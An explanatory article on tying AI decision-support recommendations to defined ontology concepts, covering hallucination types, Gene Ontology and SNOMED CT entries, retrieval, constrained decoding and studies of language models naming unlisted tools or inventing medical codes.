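# Grounding AI decision support in defined domain concepts

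## What it means to trace a recommendation to a defined concept

Decision support is software that recommends an action or a judgement to a person who decides. Such a program might warn a doctor about two interacting drugs, propose a billing code for a hospital visit, or point a lawyer to a precedent. For decades these programs mostly applied rules that people had written by hand. Many newer ones rely on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict the words likely to come next. A likely sentence can still be false, and *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* lists fabricated statements, citations and data, commonly called hallucinations, among the dangers of using these models in medicine.

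One proposed remedy is to require the system to tie each recommendation to a defined concept, meaning an entry in a list that experts maintain, such as a listed product, a medical code, a guideline statement or a legal term. If the list also records how its entries relate to one another in a form that software can process, it is an ontology. The recorded link from the recommendation to the entry is a trace. The requirement is meant to make invented entries detectable with a simple lookup and to give a person who doubts the advice somewhere to start checking it. How much it achieves depends on the kind of error the model makes and on what the trace contains.

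### False output and unsupported output

Researchers use "hallucination" for two failures that need separate names. Output can be false, meaning that it does not match the world, or unsupported, meaning that it does not match the source the system was supposed to work from, such as a patient's record. Many definitions cover both. *A roadmap for medical large language models* counts plausible content that is factually incorrect, lacks evidence or conflicts with established knowledge. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content a model generates. The physicians in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* used a much narrower one. They compared each answer with the patient's medical record and counted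 fabricated symptoms, examinations and medication histories. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different things.

Suppose a family doctor's letter states that a woman takes enalapril, a drug for high blood pressure, and is allergic to penicillin. She does take enalapril. The allergy is a mistake that dates from a childhood rash. She also smokes, which the letter leaves out, and she does not have diabetes. A language model summarises the letter, and four of its sentences fall into four different cells:

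| | The letter supports it | The letter does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "She takes enalapril." | "She smokes." (a lucky guess) |
| False | "She is allergic to penicillin." | "She has diabetes." |

A check against the letter passes both sentences in the left column and flags both in the right, including a true statement about smoking. Whether that is a false alarm (a correct answer that a check marks as wrong) depends on the purpose of the check. A doctor who wants to know what the letter contains is right to want the sentence removed, because the model had no basis for it and its next guess may be wrong. The check also passes a false statement about an allergy. Tracing is the same kind of check. It tests whether the sources support a statement, so it establishes truth only to the extent that the sources are true.

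Support can be hard to judge. Kim and colleagues reproduce an example in which a clinical note records that a patient denies having edema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid, and the model's summary has her denying leg swelling. The accompanying explanation classes this as a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body. That label is disputable, since a patient who denies edema anywhere has also denied it in her legs. The error would be clear if the note had recorded edema and the summary had placed it in the legs, because having the broader condition doesn't imply having the narrower one. To judge either case, a person or program has to know which concept is broader, and a well-made concept entry contains that information.

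### The parts of a concept entry

The Gene Ontology, biologists' shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, has an entry for the process by which chromosomes become compact before a cell divides. FlyBase's *mitotic chromosome condensation* (2026), a page in a database of fruit-fly genetics, shows the entry as it stood in a March 2026 release.

| Part | Content of the entry | What it is for |
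|---|---|---|
| Identifier | GO:0007076 | A code that software can look up, and that need not change when the wording does |
| Label | mitotic chromosome condensation | The official name, for human readers |
| Definition | Compaction of chromatin (DNA and its packaging proteins) before and during mitosis, in cells that have a nucleus | Settles what falls under the concept |
| Parents | chromosome condensation; mitotic cell cycle process | Broader concepts, linked by "is a" |
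| Other relation | part of mitotic sister chromatid segregation | The larger process to which this one belongs |
| Children | condensation of the chromosome arm; condensation of the centromere | Narrower concepts |

Mitosis is the division of a nucleus into two with the same chromosomes. The "is a" links work as they do in the edema example. Every mitotic chromosome condensation is a chromosome condensation, so whatever is true of all chromosome condensation is true of the mitotic kind, but what is true of the mitotic kind may not be true of the others. According to ZFIN's *chromosome condensation*, a page from the zebrafish database, the parent concept also covers compaction before meiosis (the division that produces eggs and sperm) and during programmed cell death. A claim about meiosis that cited GO:0007076, the entry for mitotic chromosome condensation, would cite the wrong concept even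 though the entry exists.

"Part of" works differently, since a part of a process is not a kind of that process. The distinction is easy to miss in FlyBase's tree view, which also places "regulation of mitotic chromosome condensation" under the entry, where it looks like another child. Planteome's *mitotic chromosome condensation*, the same entry in a plant database, shows the relation behind each link. There, the regulation concept has a separate relation instead of "is a", since regulating condensation is not a kind of condensation. Software that treated everything in the tree as a narrower kind of condensation would draw false conclusions even though the data is correct.

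Copies of an entry also differ between databases. Planteome lists mitotic chromosome condensation as part of two larger processes, the mitotic cell cycle and mitotic sister chromatid segregation, while FlyBase lists only the second. Institute for Systems Biology's *mitotic chromosome condensation* has the same identifier and definition, but one of its two parents is the more general "cell cycle process", and its only child is "rDNA condensation", which is absent from FlyBase's page. Entries can also become obsolete. In ZFIN's *obsolete nonrepetitive DNA condensation*, the code GO:0044852 still leads to a name and a definition, but the concept is flagged as obsolete. A lookup that tests only whether a code leads to an entry would accept it. A trace should therefore give the release of the list as well as the code, so that it can be checked later.

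### How an entry reaches the model

A language model can produce a code or a definition from its training, but nothing guarantees that the result matches the current list. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method from 2020, supplies the text when a user asks a question. A developer first divides a collection of documents or concept entries into short pieces and indexes them. A search program then picks the pieces that best match the question, by shared words, by a numerical measure of similar meaning, or by both, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The developer can update the collection without retraining the model, and the answer can cite the pieces. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) prepares an ontology for RAG by turning each entry into a short text card with its name, definition, parents, children and relations, and shows the card for GO:0007076 as an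 example.

The search can retrieve the wrong text, and the model can misread or ignore the right text. Yang and colleagues object that most such systems leave the language model to draw conclusions, so an answer may depart from the supplied facts even when those facts are correct. Kim and colleagues note that retrieval can help less when a model fails to reconcile the retrieved text with what it learned in training.

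### Five questions about a trace

A recommendation with a code beside it looks checked. Whether it is depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does the cited concept exist?
2. Is it the right one?
3. Does it support the recommendation?
4. Did the system use it?
5. Is the concept itself sound?

Before a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, a system might read the patient's record and advise against penicillin, citing the penicillin allergy listed there.

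The easiest test is whether the entries behind a recommendation exist. The advice depends on two entries, the concept of penicillin allergy in a clinical vocabulary and the line in this patient's record that refers to it, and software can look up both. The lookup catches inventions such as the drug name "Penmerol", which Kim and colleagues use to illustrate one type of hallucination. A closed vocabulary, a fixed list of the only concepts the system may name, prevents such inventions.

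Checking that the concept is the right one takes more work. The line in the record might describe nausea after a tablet, which is a side effect rather than an allergy, or it might be about the patient's mother. The concept also has to connect with the drug under consideration. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but a program that searched only for the word "penicillin" would miss it. Another example in Kim and colleagues shows this failure. The notes document a severe penicillin allergy, and the model recommends amoxicillin. An "is a" link from amoxicillin to the penicillins lets a program detect the conflict. If no entry in the vocabulary fits the patient's reaction, the system should abstain and report that no listed concept applies, because the nearest code would misdescribe the case.

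Support is where the example turns out to be incomplete. "Penicillin allergy" names a condition, and no instruction follows from a condition. The full argument has three premises:

- The patient has a penicillin allergy (from the record).
- Amoxicillin is a penicillin (from the drug vocabulary).
- Do not give patients a drug to which they are allergic (a rule of practice).

The conclusion that the doctor should not prescribe amoxicillin follows only with the last of these. The first two are descriptions, and an ontology can supply any number of descriptions without producing a recommendation. The rule has to come from somewhere else, usually a guideline, a law or a professional standard, and it may have exceptions. For example, if a pregnant patient with syphilis is allergic to penicillin, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is to desensitise her with small,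 rising doses under supervision and then treat her with penicillin. The same concept leads to the opposite advice under a different rule. A trace that stops at the concept therefore omits the premise that a doctor might most want to question. Some systems do derive answers from an ontology by strict entailment, so the answers must be true if the entries are, but these answers are further descriptions.

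A citation is faithful only if the cited material influenced the answer, and the wording of the answer cannot establish that. The model may have proposed a different antibiotic because doctors usually prescribe it for the infection in question, and added the allergy as a reason afterwards. The advice would read the same. In the system that Yang and colleagues built, the model first answers and is then prompted to list the retrieved facts its answer relied on. The model generates this list itself, so it may not match what influenced the answer. A more direct test is to delete the allergy from a copy of the record and run the system again. If the advice changes, the allergy mattered, but unchanged advice is harder to interpret because there may have been a second sufficient reason, such as a known resistance of the bacterium to penicillin.

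The last question is how clinicians apply the concept. An allergy by definition involves the immune system, but clinicians record "penicillin allergy" when a patient reports a bad reaction, which may have been an upset stomach or a rash from a virus that coincided with the treatment. According to the CDC, about 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, but under 1% of the population prove truly allergic when evaluated. On those figures, roughly nine in ten reported allergies would not be confirmed. A recommendation to avoid penicillin can therefore trace to a real code that was correctly matched, joined to a sensible rule and actually used, even though the patient could have taken penicillin safely. That advice belongs in the lower left cell of the table above, false but supported. Following it may mean she receives an antibiotic that works less well or kills a wider range of bacteria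 than necessary. Better advice would be to assess the allergy before relying on it, but checking the code would not reveal that need. Penicillin allergy has an agreed definition, but experts define some other concepts in competing ways, and the advice can then depend on which definition the developer chose.

### Errors that more knowledge does not correct

A rule that supplies concepts supplies knowledge, so its value depends on how many of a model's errors come from missing knowledge. The largest attempt to measure this in medicine is the study by Kim and colleagues. For the first version, of March 2025, the researchers ran language models through an existing benchmark of medical hallucination, with and without aids such as web search, retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They also gave models case reports from the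 *New England Journal of Medicine*, had physicians mark hallucinations in the answers by type and level of risk, and surveyed clinicians in several countries. The revised version of November 2025 covers 11 models and seven tasks. In the physicians' audit, 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations came from failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

If that holds generally, a perfect supply of medical facts would remove at most about a third of the remaining errors (28–36%). A pattern in the first version also suggests this. Recent general-purpose models started with high resistance to hallucination, and chain-of-thought prompting increased it slightly. Models built specifically for medicine often started with low resistance, so specialised training did not guarantee high resistance. The medical models were also older, so the comparison does not isolate the effect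 of medical training.

The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* advises caution about the percentage because it comes from one study and one set of evaluation data. The choice of tasks also matters. In the first version, the physicians annotated answers to three tasks: putting clinical events in chronological order, interpreting laboratory results and proposing diagnoses. A test that asks for chronology will reveal chronology errors, so to the extent that the later audit used the same tasks, its result partly reflects them. Distinguishing ignorance from bad reasoning also requires judgement. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians*, two physicians sorted diagnostic errors into five causes, including deficient knowledge, ignored clues and inadequate reasoning, and had to settle some classifications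 by discussion.

The balance of errors was very different for summarization. MedCity News (2024) reported that researchers found 327 inconsistencies about medical events, 114 instances of incorrect reasoning and three errors of chronology in 50 medical summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reasoning and chronology errors together make up about a quarter of the total. A summary mostly restates its source, so there is less to infer and more to misreport. Comparing each statement with the record should catch much of the misreporting. Diagnosis and treatment advice require inference, so the 2025 finding is more relevant to them, although newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

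A small test shows that a model can have every concept right and still reason incorrectly. A patient taking enalapril has a dry cough, a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs to which enalapril belongs, but her cough began before her first dose. Several models still attributed the cough to the drug, and according to HLTH (2026) some of them advised stopping it, which could leave her high blood pressure untreated. In some runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, first concluded that the cough came before the drug and then disregarded that conclusion. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* observes that a check that the cause preceded the effect would have avoided the mistake, without any rare medical knowledge.

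Suppose one of those models had traced its advice to "dry cough" and "enalapril", which exist in any clinical vocabulary. Both are the right concepts for this patient, the side effect is real, and the model evidently used the association. The trace fails only on support, which a lookup does not test. Fetching the entry on ACE inhibitors might even reinforce the error by showing the model the association again. A fuller trace would expose the error by recording when the cough began, when the patient took the first dose, and the rule that a side effect cannot precede the drug. A doctor could then quickly see the contradiction, and an ordinary program could find it by comparing the two dates.

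## An engineering adviser limited to 82 listed tools

Online-CADCOM, a research platform from the Technical University of Sofia, recommends software to engineers who design circuit boards, power supplies and transformers. Its database holds 82 verified tools, including design programs, simulators and calculators, and it is supposed to recommend only these. This is a simple case of a closed vocabulary, because a database lookup can catch any recommended tool that isn't listed.

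In *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026) measured how often language models recommend tools outside the list. They count each of these as a hallucination. This is the "unsupported" sense of the word, since a tool missing from the list may well exist.

### Three mechanisms, six configurations

The platform uses three mechanisms to keep a model to the list:

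- **Records.** Before the model answers, the platform puts database records into the prompt. They describe the tool in question and related tools, and end with the names of all 82.
- **List and instruction.** The prompt gives the bare names, repeats them at several points, and orders the model to recommend only these and to invent nothing.
- **JSON format.** The answer must be in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. The model has to fill in a tool name and a tool identifier.

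The restriction to listed names is only an instruction. A model that ignores it can still write any name it likes.

The experiment consisted of 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January and February 2026. Each model answered 12 test questions in each of four areas (circuit-board design, circuit-board calculators, power supplies and transformers), and answered every question three times. The researchers tested one standard model from each company in six configurations, then repeated the procedure with each company's next generation. They also tested reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, but only in the configurations with none of the three mechanisms and with all three.

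The table gives the share of tool mentions that were not on the list, averaged over the three standard models of each generation.

| Configuration | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Records only | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List and instruction only | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| JSON format only | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records, list and instruction | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

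For individual models, including the reasoning modes, the rate fell from 59–74% with no mechanism to 3.3–14.9% with all three. A model that has never seen the list can name listed tools only by chance, so the starting figure of 65% mostly reflects how little the list overlaps with the software that models tend to recommend.

The bare list with an instruction to stay on it worked better than the detailed records, even though the records also contain all the names. This suggests that the explicit instruction matters more than descriptions of the tools, although the experiment did not separate the effect of the instruction from that of repeating the list. Once the list and instruction were in place, the records lowered the rate by about one point in the first generation and hardly at all in the second. Reasoning modes brought no significant improvement when all three mechanisms were in use.

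### Why JSON alone raised the rate

Requiring JSON without supplying any names raised the average rate by 10.1 percentage points in the first generation and 15.1 in the second. The largest rise was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 60.3% to 85.4%. Menxhiqi and Marinova propose that the compulsory fields cause the increase. In free text, a model can give general advice without naming a product, but in JSON it must fill in a required name field, and without a list it takes a name from its training.

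This slot-filling explanation is untested. The obvious test is to let the model leave the field empty and see whether the rate falls, but the researchers leave that for later work. They also did not test JSON with only the records or only the list, so it is unclear how much information a model needs before the format stops doing harm.

Part of the rise may come from the measurement. In JSON answers, the scoring software could read names straight from the name field. In free text, it had to recognise unlisted products by typical endings such as "Designer" or "Suite", or from a short list of well-known programs. A check of 50 answers found that it missed 27 names in free-text answers with no mechanism, compared with one in answers with all three. The researchers point out that this makes their overall improvement look smaller than it was. For JSON alone, the bias runs in the opposite direction,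 because software that misses fewer unlisted names will report a higher rate even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The published figures can't be used to estimate how much of the 10 to 15 points this explains.

### A low rate per name and a high rate per answer

With all three mechanisms, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an average of 19 tools per answer. Of its mentions, 13.3% were unlisted, but 91.7% of its answers contained at least one unlisted tool. That is close to the roughly 93% expected if each of 19 names had the same independent chance of being unlisted (1 − 0.867^19).

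The same calculation for GPT-4.1, with 8.8 tools per answer and a rate of 5.3%, predicts 38%, close to the measured 35.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it predicts 85%, far above the measured 59%. That model's unlisted names were concentrated in questions about circuit-board design, so they affected fewer answers than the same number spread evenly would have. The rate was 26.3% for those questions and around 2% for power supplies and transformers.

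Across all models with the full set of mechanisms, 49.5% of answers contained at least one unlisted name. Menxhiqi and Marinova give a range of 35–63% in their conclusion, which is narrower than the range of their results for individual models. A developer could check every name after the model answers and delete the unlisted ones, but if a deleted tool was a step in a recommended workflow, the workflow would be incomplete and the model might have to answer again.

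### Real tools that are missing from the list

The researchers removed very generic words from the unlisted names and classified the 197 most frequent names that remained, which made up about three-quarters of the remaining mentions. None of the classified names were invented. Of their mentions, 59.3% referred to real tools outside the database, such as LTspice and Altium Designer, 22.6% were near-misses for listed names, and 18.0% were labels such as "Practical Tips" that refer to no particular product.

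The study found no invented names in its sample, but the sample covered only the most frequent names. Models recommend popular programs repeatedly, whereas an invented name may appear only once, so the remaining quarter of mentions could contain some. One researcher also did all the classification, with no second person to check it. Even so, most of what the study counts as hallucination is real software. With all three mechanisms, real but unlisted tools accounted for 2.9% of mentions, against an overall rate of about 7.4%.

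Recommending Altium Designer, which is not on the list, is an error for a company that lets its engineers use only approved software, or for a platform that promises to have verified everything it recommends. But it may be the better recommendation for a student who wants to know which program suits a project. In the previous section's table, "Altium Designer can design circuit boards" belongs with "She smokes" because it is true but the source doesn't support it. Software that checks a model's statements against an ontology with missing entries likewise flags true statements as errors.

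In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.2 with no mechanism answered a question with Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, which are real tools but not on the list. With the full set of mechanisms, it answered with KiCad, PCB Calculator and Impedance Calculator. The rate for that question fell from 100% to zero, but the new answer had one program for designing circuit boards and two calculators, where the first had three design programs. The study doesn't show whether the second answer served the engineer better, because it measured only whether tools were on the list. It also didn't check the identifiers, so an answer could pair the name KiCad with another tool's code and still pass.

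### Constrained decoding

An instruction makes unlisted names less likely. Constrained decoding makes them impossible. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. With constrained decoding, a separate program intervenes before the choice of each token:

1. It works out which tokens could continue the text so far towards an entry on the list.
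2. It masks all the others by setting their probability to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It passes these probabilities on for the choice of the next token, and repeats the procedure until the entry is complete.

Suppose a list contains only KiCad, EasyEDA and EAGLE, and each name is a single token. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

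| Candidate | Model's own probability | After masking | With "none of these" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altium Designer | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| KiCad | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| OrCAD | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| EasyEDA | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| None of these | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 |
| EAGLE | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The three listed tools have a combined probability of 0.25, so masking divides each tool's probability by 0.25, and KiCad rises from 0.15 to 0.60. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that this step never lowers the probability of a correct answer that satisfies the constraint, because it divides that probability by a number no greater than one. If the correct answer is not on the list, its probability becomes zero. If Altium Designer is the right tool here, the model's chance of naming it drops from 60% to zero, and the user sees a confident recommendation of KiCad.

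A further problem is that real names usually take several tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the mask considers only one step at a time. A model might begin with "PCB" because it assigns a high probability to an unlisted program whose name starts that way. If PCB Calculator is the only listed name with that beginning, the mask then forces the model to finish it, however low a probability the model assigned to a calculator.

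Commercial services limit how long such a list can be. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports a maximum of 1,000 values at OpenAI and failures at about 120 for Google's Gemini. The paper's method stores the list as a tree in which names with the same beginning share a branch, and works out the permitted tokens at every branching point in advance. It prepares a list of 10,000 entries in under a tenth of a second. The 82 tools of Online-CADCOM would fit within any of these limits. But constraining the name field would leave other fields open, so a model could still mention Altium Designer when describing a workflow.

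The same technique can also enforce a preference. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) applies it to recommender systems to exclude both items that don't exist and real items that are unwanted, for instance because they are too old. A developer who uses it this way decides in advance which true answers the system can't give.

### When no listed option fits

Adding "none of these" to the list lets the system abstain instead of forcing it to choose a tool. This may not be enough. In the last column of the table, KiCad is still the most likely choice at 0.50, because the model never gave much probability to abstaining. The prompt also has to explain when to abstain, and a developer has to test whether the model does so at the right times, since a model that abstains too readily withholds good advice.

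Before masking, software could also check how much of the model's probability lies outside the listed tools, and decline to recommend anything when that share is high. In the example, it was 75%. The check is imperfect because a model may put its probability on a different wording of a listed option. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking four small models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but blocking both words and allowing only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though a suitable word was always available. The prompt still asked for the blocked words, so the test was harsher than a well-designed list would be, but the result suggests that experts' official labels can cause mistakes where they differ from ordinary usage.

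A second gap arises when the list is too long for the prompt and the model receives only a retrieved shortlist. The search may miss the best tool in the database. "None of these" would then be correct for the shortlist even though the database contains a suitable tool.

### Effects on the quality of answers

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer, but researchers disagree about whether it harms the content. The most worrying results come from small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it token by token. Across three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 61.5% to 100%. The share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, although one of the three models improved.

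In a second test, one of these models turned requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid under both methods, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry. A calendar program would accept that entry, just as a lookup accepts a listed tool that doesn't suit the job.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss to requesting a format rather than enforcing it. In six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and enforcement accounted for 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when a format was requested but not enforced. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes how widely that result applies, arguing that the tasks were too easy for strong models. In its tests, Anthropic's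 Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points under structured output on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open-weight models with and without enforcement of the output format, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Accuracy with enforcement was equal or higher. Some gains were large because the model had rarely produced valid JSON on its own. Restricting the content of the answer as well as its format raised accuracy by as much as a further 17.4 points. The largest gain was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, where the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. This restriction helped because it contained correct information about the answer. A list of tools helps in the same way if it includes the right tool, but otherwise it rules out the correct answer.

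Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with this, since Ray asked for the same object with both methods. It comes from a single model of 1.5 billion parameters, and Ray doesn't identify the cause. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails when the enforced format excludes a layout that would otherwise count as correct, which is one possible explanation. All these experiments used tasks such as arithmetic, logic, science questions and letter puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing a suitable product from a list.

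Ray nevertheless agrees with Lee and colleagues that the model should work out its answer in free text before the constraint is applied. In a small comparison by Ray, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, against 26.8% when the model had to write the constrained answer directly. With a tool adviser, this order also lets a reader see when the list forced the choice, as when the model argues for Altium Designer in the free text but the constrained field contains KiCad.

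### Decisions without a written list

Online-CADCOM's developers could close one gap by adding Altium Designer to the database, since its manufacturer has already described what it does. Other decisions depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) discuss a research team deciding whether to answer a funding agency's call for proposals. The agency's criteria are in writing, but the team's own priorities and its sense of what counts as innovative may be known only to experienced members. Retrieval can't supply that unwritten knowledge, so a model asked for advice will guess.

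The proposed method is to question an expert and write down the missing rule. A language model helps list the factors that matter, and the expert then judges combinations of them. Twenty yes-or-no factors produce over a million combinations, so the method assumes monotonicity, meaning that improving one factor never makes the decision worse.

Their example has three yes-or-no questions: has the team understood the call, does it have the resources, and is the approach innovative? There are eight possible combinations of answers. Suppose the expert says that an innovative approach justifies going on even if the other two answers are no. The three combinations that add a yes to one or both of the others must then be acceptable too, so this judgement settles four cases. If the expert also rejects a proposal where the team has understood the call and has the resources but the approach is not innovative,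 the remaining three cases must be unacceptable because they are no better on any factor, so two judgements settle all eight cases.

The system's advice can now cite defined concepts, which a colleague can question. Under this rule, the team would continue with a proposal even though it has no resources for it and hasn't understood the call. An expert might defend the rule as a reason to keep exploring a good idea, or might notice, after seeing it written down, that it needs another condition. The method also depends on monotonicity, which Kovalerchuk and Fegley accept does not hold for every decision. For example, more staff may help a project up to a point and then slow it down. The system could not safely use an expert's answers about such a factor to infer the cases nobody asked about.

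## Medical codes that language models invent

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of disorders, findings, procedures, body parts and other clinical concepts that hospitals and software companies use to record patients' details in a form programs can process. Unlike the names of 82 engineering tools, its codes are too numerous to fit easily into a prompt. One company's annotated training notes alone cover 380,588 identifiers. Without help, a language model must recall the codes from its training, and it often writes codes that do not exist.

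In entity linking, a program picks out a phrase in a clinical note, such as "pneumonia", and attaches the code for that concept, 233604007. Other software can then find every patient with pneumonia, however the doctors worded the diagnosis, or warn a doctor who is about to prescribe an unsuitable drug. The program has to interpret the note as well as have the codes. In a row of blood results, "K" means potassium, and "admitted" may mean that a patient acknowledged something rather than that they were admitted to hospital.

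### The parts of a SNOMED CT code

Nothing about the number 233604007 suggests pneumonia. SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* explains that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its digits. Editors usually number new concepts in the arbitrary order in which they add them, according to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*, so the only way to learn what a code means is to look up the whole of it. The code does have a structure, however:

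| Part | In 233604007 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | 233604 | Distinguishes this entry from others |
| Partition identifier | 00 | Shows that the code stands for a concept from the International Edition |
| Check digit | 7 | Lets software detect a mistyped code |

National bodies and companies can add their own concepts in extensions. The codes for these concepts also contain a seven-digit number identifying the organisation that issued them.

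SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* sets out how software tests the last digit:

1. Start with a running value of 0 and take the digits from right to left.
2. Replace each digit with another, using a table that depends on the digit's position.
3. Combine the result with the running value, using a ten-by-ten table, to get the new running value.
4. Accept the code only if the final value is 0.

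For 233604007 the running values are 7, 6, 1, 1, 5, 7, 9, 3 and 0, so the code passes. With one wrong digit, as in 233614007, the calculation ends at 5 and the code fails. The method catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. Its designers intended it for human typing and copying errors, but it also catches most guessed codes. Each sequence of leading digits has exactly one valid check digit, so a random last digit would pass one time in ten.

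### Coding hospital discharge summaries

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 invent SNOMED CT codes. They used 272 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave, and set aside 68 for testing. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the March 2025 US Edition of SNOMED CT.

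Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing system, and they used the company's own software to re-annotate the test set. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then removed 13% of the links that the software had added. They acknowledge that the re-annotation favours their product. This bias affects every accuracy figure, because a model scores well by agreeing with the company's annotations. It does not affect the count of invented codes, because whether a code exists does not depend on who annotated the notes.

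The experiment had four settings. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Setting | The model's task | Invented, of all codes | Invented, of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | Give a code for each phrase | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% |
| Exact positions | Find phrases, count the characters to locate them, give codes | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% |
| Quoted phrases | Find and quote phrases, give codes | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% |
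| Retrieval | Find phrases, then choose from five codes that a search returns for each | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% |

The two columns of percentages differ because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure 80 times and 20 different invented codes once each. Invented codes then make up 20% of everything it wrote, but 20 of the 21 distinct codes. Born and colleagues' headline figure of 20–55% is the share of distinct codes that were invented. The lower figure, 11–19%, is the share of all codes written, and is the one to use for estimating how much of a patient's record would be unusable.

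Born and colleagues call it a paradox that models invented more codes when they received the correct phrases. The prompts may explain this. A model given the phrases had to return exactly one numeric code for each and could not decline, whereas a model that finds its own phrases can skip a difficult one. A compulsory field may have had a similar effect on the engineering adviser in the previous section. But models still invented 12–19% of their codes in the exact-positions setting, where they were told to abstain by writing nine zeros if they were uncertain.

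### Kinds of invented code

Almost all the invented codes break the format rules, usually because the check digit is wrong. Born and colleagues write in their conclusion that about a third of the erroneous codes break these rules, but their tables imply a share of 96–99% among the distinct invented codes in the three settings without retrieval. A third is closer to the average share among all distinct codes, including the real ones. A short program that checks the format could therefore reject most invented codes without a copy of SNOMED CT.

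Arithmetic alone cannot detect some errors. GPT-5.2 sometimes ignored the instruction to use SNOMED CT and gave codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and other observations. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code and sometimes the code for the largest dimension of a tumour. The models also gave some codes from the SNOMED CT extensions of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Those codes are real, but another hospital's software may not recognise them.

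Between 3% and 5% of distinct codes were real but withdrawn, and this share fell to under 1% with retrieval. Withdrawn codes can pass a simple lookup, like the obsolete Gene Ontology entry in the first section. The study seems to have counted at least some of them as existing. In GPT-5.2's exact-positions results, 18.7% of distinct codes were malformed and another 4.6% were withdrawn, a total of 23.3%, but the researchers counted only 19.5% as non-existent.

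The US National Library of Medicine publishes its edition every March and September, while the International Edition comes out monthly, so a new code can be valid in one edition and absent from the other.

The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases with the most invented codes for each model and setting, and found that at least half had a real code somewhere in the reference annotations. Lack of a suitable concept was therefore not the main reason for the inventions.

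### Existing codes that were still wrong

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. Opus and Sonnet each invented one code even when given five real ones, and constrained decoding would have prevented this. But accuracy scores did not improve in the same way.

| | Quoted phrases | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 68.5–72.3% | 15.6–20.4% |
| Recall | 31.8–55.3% | 23.3–25.5% |
| Overlap | 4.8–9.0% | 11.7–14.6% |
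| Overlap with partial credit | 17.1–27.3% | 41.1–45.4% |

Precision is the share of a model's answers that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model reproduces. To calculate the overlap for a concept, the researchers divide the number of characters that both the model and the reference assign to it by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Born and colleagues conclude from the low recall that retrieval makes answers safer but less complete.

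The fall in precision and recall may be partly an artefact of the scoring. With quoted phrases, Opus had a recall of 55.3%, but when it was given every correct phrase, it assigned the right code to only 45.3% of them. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 45.0% and 29.8%. A model should not do better when it also has to find the phrases, so the scores for quoted phrases probably count a phrase as correct even when its code is wrong. If the retrieval scores also require the right code, the two columns measure different things. Overlap, which does depend on the code, rose with retrieval.

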